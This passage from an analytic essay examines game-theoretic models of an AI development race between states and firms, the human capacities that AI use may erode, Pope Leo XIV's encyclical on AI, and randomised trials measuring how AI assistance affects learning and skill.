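| W = 1, 15% risk, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 5% risk | C above 2.9 | C above 5.2 |
| 30% risk | C above 0.6 | C above 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a state more willing to pause if its rival pauses too, but less willing if its rival races. This is because the same number sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it brings. A state that accepts a 30% risk gets a head start of 3, wins 95% of the time against a pausing rival, and leaves that rival with almost nothing to gain from caution. This link between danger and speed is an assumption. If racers could take large risks without becoming much faster, the last threshold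 would be far lower.

The value of C is also unknown. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the cost as high. They point to the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, to opinion polls, to the Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries, and to the new government institutes for AI safety. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether any government puts C at 1 or at 10. Most date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration's plan for "winning the race". The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and has since called for a ban on superintelligence.

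### Whether defeat is as bad as catastrophe

Katzke and Futerman similarly conclude that anyone who accepts the reasons for racing should prefer that nobody race. They accept for the sake of argument, as advocates of racing believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But they argue that a system strong enough to defeat a superpower would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very fast to stay ahead of every rival, and control is hardest when capabilities grow fast. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the means to overthrow their own democracy.

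How a state ranks its fears matters more than the argument suggests. Katzke and Futerman say that a state concerned with survival treats both being at an enemy's mercy and human extinction as worst cases. If the two are equally bad, C in Roussel and colleagues' model is 0 when W = 1, which is well inside the range where the race is a prisoner's dilemma. With equal rivals and σ = 0.1, a state would then match a rival's pause only if racing carried a risk of about 50% or more. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They also count the danger of war, which could make the total risk much higher than 15%, but they do not estimate it.

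Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds itself, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Suppose it also regards a Chinese superintelligence as a disaster whether or not China can control it. The United States will then build one despite the danger to humanity, and an agreement would change its mind only by reducing the chance that China builds one to below 10%. Some people, however, consider human extinction far worse than a rival's victory. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

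In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that advocates of racing underestimate the dangers and overestimate the benefits, since the winner might not gain decisive power over the losers. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest and that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would serve everyone better. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, they think W is lower and C higher than people suppose. A lower W helps only so much, since even at W = 0.7, equal rivals with a C of 3 or 4 still have to trust each other.

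The two arguments also support each other less than their shared conclusion suggests. Much of the danger Katzke and Futerman describe depends on their assumption of a decisive advantage. Someone who doubts that advantage, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, has less reason to race but also needs another reason to think the danger is extreme.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, leaves open whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game (which RAND calls a coordination game). In its model, each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates and neglects risk. If either accelerates, both are harmed. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds this shared harm, and in a trust game if it does not.

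For example, suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 40, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of being first. If neither accelerates, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 70. Accelerating alone raises this to 82, minus the shared cost. If that cost is 10, the country can expect 72 and accelerates. If it is 15, the country can expect 67 and prefers to hold back if its rival does.

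In this single-decision version, no harm is great enough to make a country hold back against a rival that accelerates, because one accelerating country is enough to cause all of it. This version has no equivalent of Safe Harmony. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can reduce the danger a little by pausing alone, while RAND assumes it can't reduce the danger at all. The practical difference is small, since a lone pause cuts the risk only from 15% to 12% in the worked case.

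### Racing over time

Real developers decide repeatedly and can respond to their rivals, so the RAND report also models a game with many rounds, any of which might bring AGI. In this version, a country can adopt a "grim trigger" strategy, holding back until the other accelerates and then accelerating for good. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat can sustain restraint, provided that both countries do better in the meantime when both hold back than when both accelerate. The more likely AGI is to arrive in the next round, the weaker the threat of later punishment becomes. Abraham and colleagues thus give a reason why believing AGI is imminent makes cooperation harder just when people think it most urgent. A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and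 finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Researchers have also built race games for experiments. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an unsafe company risks only its own winnings. Two companies that always play safe earn 59 each. One that always plays unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster. Safe play by both is stable only if the risk of disaster from always playing unsafe is at least 51.5%, and unsafe play by both remains stable until that risk passes 92.1%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies. In every round the unsafe choice pays more, and any loss comes only later, as risk accumulates. A manager whose bonus depends on the next release would notice the gain long before the loss.

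The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in response to Amodei's call for pacing. They ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what that research can handle. When it exceeds that limit, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently.

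If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a trust game. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium, but permanent racing by both firms is not. In one example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety research moves half as fast as a firm at full speed. The boundaries between the three ranges are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less by keeping to its speed.

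The low range is a problem for the second premise. In that range, two evenly matched firms both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither would rather go slower. Their profits also leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took social losses into account would find it easier to pace. If the companies are in this range, assurance that their rivals would slow down will not make them do the same, and a government would have to make racing less profitable.

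In the moderate range, a leader's expectations about its rival can be enough to determine whether it races or slows down. In one case, if a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up and then has to race again, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. If the rival would also slow down once it drew level, the same pause would lead to lasting safety, and the leader would choose it.

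Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. When Fudenberg and Koh let the firms in their model hide new capabilities for a fixed period before deployment, pacing in part of the moderate range survives only if that period is short enough, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. A company that holds back a finished model for months of safety tests creates this kind of delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams become more reckless when they know each other's abilities, but each team decides only once and cannot respond to the others. Where rivals can retaliate, openness about internal progress is more likely to help than harm.

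### More players, divided governments and different fears

Most of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by pointing to the concentration of computing power and talent, but they expect that more states would make a pause harder. In a trust game, for example, if a state has four rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do so is only about 66%. Going by the two-player thresholds, that might be enough if C were 5 but not if it were 2.

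Treating a state as a single actor may be a worse simplification. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government also plays an electoral game every four years, which can favour decisions that hurt the country later. The RAND report assumes that governments guide their companies' choices, but American companies set much of the pace. The US and Chinese governments might be in a trust game while their companies are still better off racing. An agreement between the two governments would then not slow AI development until each government made its own companies comply.

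Abraham and colleagues also assume that both sides see the same risks and rewards. Suppose instead that one government puts C at 1 and the other at 5, in the case with σ = 0.1. The first races whatever the other does. The second would gladly pause if the first did too, but it can see that the first won't, so it races as well. Inspections would not help, because they would only confirm that the first government was racing. The two would have to agree more closely about the danger before both would pause, so shared research on AI risks has strategic as well as scientific value.

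None of the models measures the loss of human capacities that concerns some critics. C stands for a catastrophe after people lose control of AI. A safe win counts as 1 even if AI remains under control but slowly replaces every human skill, including writing, diagnosis and decision-making.

A country whose doctors forget how to diagnose bears most of that loss itself, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both rivals, whichever of them built it. The country therefore has a reason to protect those skills at home without waiting for a treaty, although competition among the people and firms that use AI may work against such efforts.

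## Which human capacities are at stake, and what eroding them means

Critics who say that AI weakens people worry about different losses. Some fear that accountants will lose their accounting skills, and others fear that lonely teenagers will come to prefer chatbots to friends. The reasons to worry about these two losses have little in common, and a policy that prevents one may do nothing to prevent the other.

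### Five kinds of capacity

Skill and knowledge range from long division to reading an X-ray. They are the easiest capacities to test, because an examiner can take the tool away and see what the person can still do. Employers also pay for them, and Work Shift's *AI Can’t Augment What It Erodes* warns that workers may keep their jobs but lose the skills that make them employable.

Independent judgement is the ability to weigh reasons and reach a view of one's own. A student can know three theories of inflation and still adopt whichever one a chatbot recommends. Anthropic's researchers looked for threats to this ability in 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), an essay in The New Atlantis by a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, summarises their findings. One in every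 few thousand conversations had the potential for "severe disempowerment", in which AI shapes a person's beliefs or actions so heavily that it compromises their judgement. About 1 in 60, or some 25,000, had the potential for mild disempowerment. Because the researchers counted potential, the figures don't show how many people actually stopped thinking for themselves.

Moral judgement is the ability to see what a situation demands and to answer for what one does. A manager who has to dismiss one of two employees can let software rank their output, but she still has to decide how much it matters that one has a sick child, and she has to face the one she dismisses.

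Creativity means making something new that is worth having. Rebecca Winthrop, an education researcher at Brookings, likes technology and is content to use AI as a specialist tool, but objects to handing brainstorming to a chatbot. The Hastings Center's *Don’t Settle for Plastic Flowers* cites her view that human creativity is "something to protect and nurture".

The ability to form relationships depends on attention, patience and a willingness to compromise. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, Sherry Turkle, who has long studied how people relate to machines, sees a threat to empathy and to "our sense of what it means to be human".

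Most activities need several of these capacities at once. A good nurse knows the right dose, notices when a chart looks wrong, and can sit with a frightened patient. AI could work out the dose and leave the nurse more time to sit with patients, or it could take over all three tasks.

### How people lose a capacity or never gain it

Writers on AI use several terms for harm to human capacities, sometimes interchangeably. The example of a doctor who reads scans shows how the terms differ.

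| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive offloading | Handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself | She lets software measure a tumour |
| Deskilling | Losing an ability one had, for want of practice | After years with the software, she misses tumours she would once have seen |
| Never acquiring a skill | Starting with the tool and not learning the task | Her trainee has never read a scan unaided |
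| Automation bias | Giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants | She sees a shadow but dismisses it because the software found nothing |
| Uncritical acceptance | Taking an AI's answer without examining it | She signs the software's report without opening the scan |

Offloading need not weaken people's abilities. The AEI council defines it in The New Atlantis as a physical activity that reduces the mental work of processing information, which would cover writing a shopping list. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026), a research institute in Munich, sees offloading to AI as a way to free people "to expand their mental capacity and creativity". Offloading leads to deskilling only if the task was the person's main way of practising a skill and nothing replaces it. For example, a doctor who lets software measure tumours still practises finding them.

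Deskilling and never acquiring a skill look alike from outside. Suppose an older doctor can no longer read scans without AI, and her trainee never learned to. She may notice the loss and can probably recover some of the skill with practice. He has no earlier ability to compare with, and once the last doctors who learned without AI retire, there may be nobody left to teach him.

The difference also matters in private life. The council retells a conversation, first published in the New York Times, between a 66-year-old woman called Celeste and her son Ernie, who disliked her new boyfriend, a ChatGPT character named Max. Ernie said that people grow in love by disagreeing and compromising. Celeste agreed, and thought that children, who still need to learn those lessons, should not have such chatbots. She had been married twice and felt she had already learned them.

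Automation bias and uncritical acceptance are failures on a particular occasion, and even a highly skilled person can commit them. A doctor showing automation bias looks at the evidence but weighs it badly, while one who accepts a recommendation uncritically doesn't look at the evidence at all, which may be due to her workload rather than her character. The council describes Maven, an American military system that uses AI to help select targets, in which a human formally takes each decision. News reports suggest that the operator has nowhere near enough time to check the information behind each decision, so even an operator with excellent judgement might have no chance to use it.

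Erosion, as critics of AI usually mean it, is a lasting decline in what people can do for themselves, or a failure to develop the ability at all. A study that finds people accepting wrong answers from a chatbot does not by itself show that they have lost an ability. Repeated acceptance can cause erosion, though, because someone who always accepts the chatbot's answer gets no practice.

Performance is therefore also a poor guide to capacity, because a person may do better work with AI while becoming less able to do it alone. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that people without AI glasses would one day be at a "cognitive disadvantage", as he would be without his contact lenses. But contact lenses correct poor eyesight that he already had, and wearing them does not weaken his eyesight. If AI glasses weakened the wearer's memory or attention, they would cause part of the disadvantage they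 then relieved.

People can also keep a capacity but lose the power to use it. Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old prisoner in Louisiana, was preparing for a parole hearing when officials told him that his score from a risk algorithm called TIGER had made him ineligible. His clean disciplinary record in prison no longer counted. TIGER is simple and has little in common with a frontier model, but the council uses the case to show how a system can make a person's choices irrelevant. Alexander could still decide to reform his life, but he had lost influence over the outcome. His situation is closer to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

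### What Pope Leo XIV asks for

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, or papal letter setting out Catholic teaching, on 25 May 2026. He had signed it ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date suggests that AI is a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

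Leo holds that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation" and that nobody may entrust AI with lethal and irreversible decisions, according to Mothership's *Moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation* (2026). This claim goes further than saying that AI makes mistakes. If moral judgement were only calculation, a system with a low enough error rate could take over the decision. If Leo is right, even a targeting system that never hit the wrong building would leave something undone, because no person would have judged that the strike was justified. The AEI council comes close to the same view. It says that the error rate of such systems "certainly matters", whether it is 10 percent or 0.1 percent, but is just as worried that nobody might be answerable for the errors.

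The press made the encyclical's position on speed sound simpler than it is. McElwee reported for Reuters that Leo urged governments to slow the development of AI systems and regulate them closely, and one newspaper ran a version of the story as *Pope Leo urges world to 'slow down' on AI* (2026). The headline of NTD's *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed* (2026) also refers to developing AI, but the article quotes the encyclical as defending, "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI". Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026) led instead with regulation and Leo's wish that developers work for the common good rather than profit.

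Leo asks for AI to be adopted more slowly at times, for a politics able to slow things down, and for people to "disarm" AI by ridding it of competitive thinking. None of these is a request that a laboratory stop training its next model.

The request about adoption fits the worry about human capacities best, because people lose skills through the AI they use. A school could follow it by keeping chatbots out of lessons for a year, even if every laboratory went on at full speed. The request about politics is for governments to have the power to slow AI, which they could have without using. This power could cover development as well as adoption, so McElwee's reading has some basis, but McElwee treats a request for the power to slow AI as a demand to slow it.

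"Disarming" AI addresses the motives of the people who race. McElwee reports that Leo also wants competition between AI companies to cool. If the companies cared less about beating each other, development might well slow without anyone ordering it. But an appeal to conscience is more likely to work if the companies are in a trust game than in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Accounts from outside the Church

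A reader can reach similar conclusions without sharing Leo's faith. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in a 2015 paper that people can suffer "moral deskilling". She described moral judgement as partly a skill, which people build through practice much as a machinist does, and argued that technology can take away the chances to practise. Her examples included automated weapons and social robots. A son who leaves his father's care to a robot saves himself a great deal of work, but gets less practice at being patient with someone who needs him. Vallor thought technology could also improve people's moral skills, so the risk depends on how it is designed and used.

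Vallor later objected to calling AI systems "superhuman", in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024). In 2023 she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns that humans may lose control of such systems, how a system without empathy, conscious self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She accepts that AI is dangerous in critical infrastructure and in weapons, and that governments urgently need to control it better. But she argues that people who call a fast problem-solver "more than human" have already reduced human beings to slow problem-solvers, and that this devalues human agency.

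Vallor never claimed that AI systems would stay bad at tasks, so the fact that they have become far more capable since she wrote does not refute her. It would count against her if they turned out to be conscious, which she firmly denies, but the argument about moral deskilling would still hold. A person who lets someone else, conscious or not, make all her decisions gets no practice at deciding.

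Her point about language has practical consequences. If a hospital thinks of doctors as devices for producing diagnoses, it will replace them once software produces better diagnoses, without asking what else they did for their patients.

"Offloading Ourselves" is the founding document of the AEI council. Brian Boyd wrote it on behalf of 19 members, with contributions from two others. Its arguments are open to people of any religion or none, though several members are theologians and Boyd is the US faith liaison of the Future of Life Institute. The council wants to ask who we are and who we hope to become before it asks what to do about AI, and the document proposes neither a pause nor a law.

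Its main argument is that habitually letting AI write causes small losses that become noticeable only as they add up. Each time a tired person does it, the benefit is obvious and the loss is close to nothing. But a manager who lets AI draft 20 emails a day gives up about 5,000 chances a year to think about what she wants to say and to whom. The writer Meghan O'Rourke, whom the council quotes, began using ChatGPT because a chronic illness left her short of energy, and at first it gave her back a sense of control. After she trained it on her own books, it began to return sharp versions of what she was trying to say, and she felt as if a ghost "had colonized my brain".

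The argument depends on the belief that habits form character, which The Hastings Center lists first among the five presuppositions that the council's members share. Most people believe something similar, but the belief does not settle which habits matter. Someone who dictates every email to an assistant has not obviously become a worse person, and to judge whether they have, we need to know why the ability to write emails was worth having.

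### Valued for results, or as part of a good life

People value some abilities for what they produce and others because using them is part of living well. The council illustrates the difference with two speakers. Zuckerberg, in his remark about glasses, treats thinking as a way to keep up with colleagues or competitors. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, valued a free mind for more than getting ahead. At the opening of a school in 1894, he said that to deny people education was to deny them "the means of freedom".

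One way to tell whether someone values a capacity for itself or only for its results is to imagine a machine that reliably gives the same results for free, and ask whether the person would still miss anything. The answer can differ from person to person. A commuter and a hill-walker may both be able to read a map, but only the hill-walker would miss doing it.

According to Work Shift, people in the mid-1970s feared that the pocket calculator would degrade the skills of students then and in all later generations. Few adults today would mind being slow at long division, so this seems to be an ability valued for its results. Dakota Digital Academy's *How AI is Stealing Our Autonomy* cites a Scientific American article that finds mathematics lessons more dynamic and creative since calculators became common. This suggests that something better took the place of mental arithmetic, which is good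 enough for an ability valued for its results, but it doesn't show that mental arithmetic survived.

But a chatbot, unlike a calculator, can give a wrong answer even when the user makes no mistake, so somebody has to check its work. Checking usually takes the same knowledge as doing the work. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who had written an optimistic book about working with AI, later asked how anyone can learn to verify work in a field "when the AI itself prevents them from developing mastery". Even a person who cares only about results therefore has a reason to keep some skills, at least until AI's work no longer needs checking.

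**Satellite navigation.** Almost everybody has accepted this trade. The council mentions research suggesting that people who depend on GPS have less grey matter in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, though this link could arise because people with a poor sense of direction rely on GPS more. It also describes competitors in orienteering, who cross unfamiliar forests with a map and compass and enjoy a close connection with the land. Finding the way is their reason for going. A society can let most people forget how to navigate without GPS as long as those who want to learn still can.

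In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered the art of writing to Thamus, a king of Egypt. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and that they will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a written text cannot answer questions and gives every reader the same words.

Thamus was partly right, since poets who could recite whole epics from memory became rare once people could look the epics up. But people also gained a great deal from writing, including arguments too long to memorize, and we know of his objection only because Plato wrote it down. Socrates complained that written words can't answer questions or adapt to the reader, and a chatbot can do both. But it may do worse than a book on Thamus's complaint that writing makes students seem wise without being so. A reader who copied from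 a book at least had to find the passage, whereas a chatbot can give a student who has read nothing an essay that seems wise.

Memory also does things that an archive cannot. The council follows Augustine, the fourth-century theologian, in holding that people use memory to interpret their experience and form a sense of who they are. People can safely leave phone numbers to a device, but it is less clear that they could do the same with their reasons for leaving a marriage.

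Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a condolence letter to a friend whose wife has died, and he signs it. The letter may well be better than anything he could have written. In a study the council cites, evaluators rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6 percent of physicians' answers to the same questions. If the letter's only purpose is to comfort the friend, the chatbot may be the better author.

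Most people would still feel that something was wrong, and the friend probably would too if he found out. A letter of condolence shows that somebody stopped and thought about him. If a machine wrote it, the words no longer show this, however well chosen they are. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had a similar complaint about hospitals that put the same cheap plastic flowers in every room, and called it "plastic flowers syndrome".

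The writer also loses something. According to The Hedgehog Review's *The Word Made Lifeless*, people give themselves a more definite identity when they put their thoughts into words. The man who struggles for an hour over three sentences has to work out what his friend's wife meant to him and what his friend might need. The letter may still be clumsy, but writing it may give him a better idea of how to behave at the funeral.

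These objections don't apply to every use of AI in such a letter. Someone writing in a foreign language might ask it to correct their grammar, and someone who would otherwise send nothing might ask how people usually begin. Stanford's Noora chatbot goes further by helping people with autism practise responding to others. These uses leave the caring to the person, and may help them do it better.

### Whether AI only trades old skills for new ones

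Defenders of AI reply that people have always exchanged old skills for new ones and have mostly gained by it. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that gunpowder put archers out of work, as the printing press did scribes and personal computers did many secretaries. It says that each advance brought progress for society but also a loss of jobs and skills. On this view, the fear for human capacities is an old mistake, one that people made about calculators within living memory.

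The reply is strong where people value a skill for its results. It would be odd to slow a technology to preserve skill with a card index. The reply also fits cases where AI gives people abilities they never had. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame, used ChatGPT to make practice problems that her screen reader could handle, and passed science and mathematics courses that had been inaccessible to her. ChatGPT did not replace a skill she already had, and she learned the mathematics herself.

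Plough's *What Problem Does ChatGPT Solve* distinguishes such cases from harmful ones by the kind of struggle a tool removes. Relieving "frustrating" struggle helps people do good work, but removing "productive" struggle weakens them. Simon learned from struggling with the mathematics, but not from struggling with unreadable worksheets. According to the article, there is no clear line between the two kinds, since tedious work sometimes turns out to have been essential. This is a problem for beginners, who are least able to tell which kind of struggle they are in.

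The reply also assumes that people use the time they save well. In *Not Letting AI Master Us*, MacLean notes that the economist Tyler Cowen spends his reading Trollope's novels, but doubts that this is typical. The gains also don't always go to the people who bear the loss. Printing, for example, benefited readers at the expense of scribes, especially older ones.

Earlier tools took over one kind of task and left people free to move to a harder one. Pupils with calculators could spend more time working out which calculation to do. A general-purpose model can often work that out too, and then do the next step as well. People can keep moving to harder tasks only as long as there are some they do better than the model or have some reason to keep doing themselves.

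The idea of a trade fails for a different reason when the capacity given up is independent and moral judgement, because a person needs judgement to decide whether a trade is worth making. Someone who has given up long division for algebra can still judge that it was a good exchange, but someone who has stopped forming her own views has to rely on the chatbot's answer about whether she was right to stop.

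Relationships don't fit the idea well either, because the part a machine would take over is often what the other person wanted. The council imagines a busy mother who clones her voice so that it can read bedtime stories while she answers email. Her children hear the story, but no new skill of hers will make up for the evenings they didn't spend together. Creativity fits the idea in part. A firm that needs a jingle can get it from a machine and lose nothing it cares about, but O'Rourke says that a writer who stops writing loses "the felt life of the mind at work".

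## What studies show about AI use and human skill

To test the third premise, that AI weakens human capacities, researchers have to measure what people can do without AI after they have used it. The timing of the test also matters, because a pupil tested ten minutes after a lesson with a chatbot might have forgotten everything a month later, or have caught up with her classmates. Performance with AI, performance just after losing it and long-term ability can all differ, and most experiments so far have measured only the first two.

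The most reliable studies are randomised trials, which give the AI to a random subset of participants. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the AI rather than from the kind of people who choose to use it.

### Mathematics practice in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in PNAS in 2025, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and they then sat an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

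The groups differed only in how they practised. One had its textbook and notes. A second, called GPT Base, also had a chat window, similar to ChatGPT's, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third, GPT Tutor, used the same model, but teachers had given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to offer hints without revealing the answer.

During practice, the pupils without AI averaged 28 marks out of 100. Those with GPT Base averaged 42, or 48% better, and those with GPT Tutor averaged about 64, or 127% better. In the exam, the pupils without AI averaged 32. The GPT Base group scored about five marks, or 17%, lower, though going by the paper's standard errors, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the pupils without AI.

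Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch" and so had not engaged with the material. Another possible reason for the fall is that GPT-4 taught the pupils mistakes. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time. But the pupils' exam results were not clearly worse on the types of problem where the model often reasoned wrongly.

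Pupils who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam when they had not. A school that judged by practice marks would also have overestimated the benefit of GPT Tutor, since the tool more than doubled those marks but did not measurably improve exam results.

Pupils took the exam at the end of the same session, so the trial shows what they learned from a single period of practice. It is better evidence that they failed to learn a skill than that they lost one. It covers one school, one subject and a model from 2023. FutureEd, an education think tank, says that pupils who studied with AI learned less than those who practised without it, but this summary leaves out the group that had hints.

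### Adults who gave up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials of a newer model, GPT-5, with American adults recruited online. In the first two trials people solved fraction problems, and in the third they answered questions about pairs of short texts. The fraction assistant already had the solution to every problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading problems, the researchers removed the AI, and everybody did three more problems alone.

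| Trial | People analysed | Correct without AI: AI group / control group | Skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve three without knowing any fractions. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with. In the second trial, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in that trial was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first, and is the better estimate.

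Some of that gap may reflect a loss of patience rather than ability. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by skipping. In the second trial, a skipped problem counted as wrong, and the extra skipping could explain up to half of the six-point gap. The difference in skipping in that trial was small enough to be due to chance, though it was significant in the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to find unaided work more of an effort, and that people who never work unaided don't find out what they are capable of.

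A simpler explanation for part of the result is lack of practice. Just before the final problems, the control group had worked through a dozen similar ones by hand, while many in the AI group had not. Liu and colleagues accept that AI at least took the place of practice. The trials did not include a third group that spent the same 10 or 15 minutes reading a magazine, and such a group might have done no better than the people with AI.

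In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they got 65% of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or explanations got 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. They may have been more able or more determined from the start, so their score doesn't show that hints are harmless. The same was presumably true of the people who had AI and chose not to use it, who got 89% even though they had worked unaided, like the control group.

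Each person used the AI for only a few minutes and took the test immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Workers learn on the job, and a junior programmer who lets AI write her code may not learn enough to check it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 mostly junior software engineers. All knew the programming language Python, but none knew Trio, a library (ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and some had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

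The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the second group's score, though Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, describes it as scoring "17% lower". In the Turkish school, the 17% fall was relative and came to only about five marks out of 100. The programmers' scores differed most on debugging (finding out why code fails), a skill people need most if AI writes the code. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and several spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

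From screen recordings, the researchers sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
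| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. The average harm may therefore hide a large harm to some people and none to others. However, each person chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask about concepts may be more curious or experienced. The 86% average comes from only two people, so it is very weak evidence. Anthropic says that the analysis does not establish cause, and that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict what people can do later.

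Developers' own accounts of longer use are mixed. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply with AI than they had by reading, searching, and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, they had also stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, because AI answered those questions. This may save senior colleagues time, but it also gives beginners fewer chances to get to know them.

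Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found more encouraging results. About 37% described doing work they couldn't have done before, and some said they had learned new skills with AI.

People are poor judges of what AI does for them, though. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous evidence review submitted to a 2026 conference, cites a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced developers worked on their own software with the AI tools of early 2025. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The Turkish pupils also misjudged their learning, so the junior developers' worries and the optimism at Microsoft are no substitute for a test.

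### Experienced doctors on days without AI

All of these trials tested people who were practising or learning. Deskilling is harder to study, and the best-known evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The program recognises images and has little in common with a chatbot.

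The centres then used the program on some days but not others, and the researchers studied the examinations done without it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the program, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% in relative terms. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors would have missed adenomas in 60 more people per thousand.

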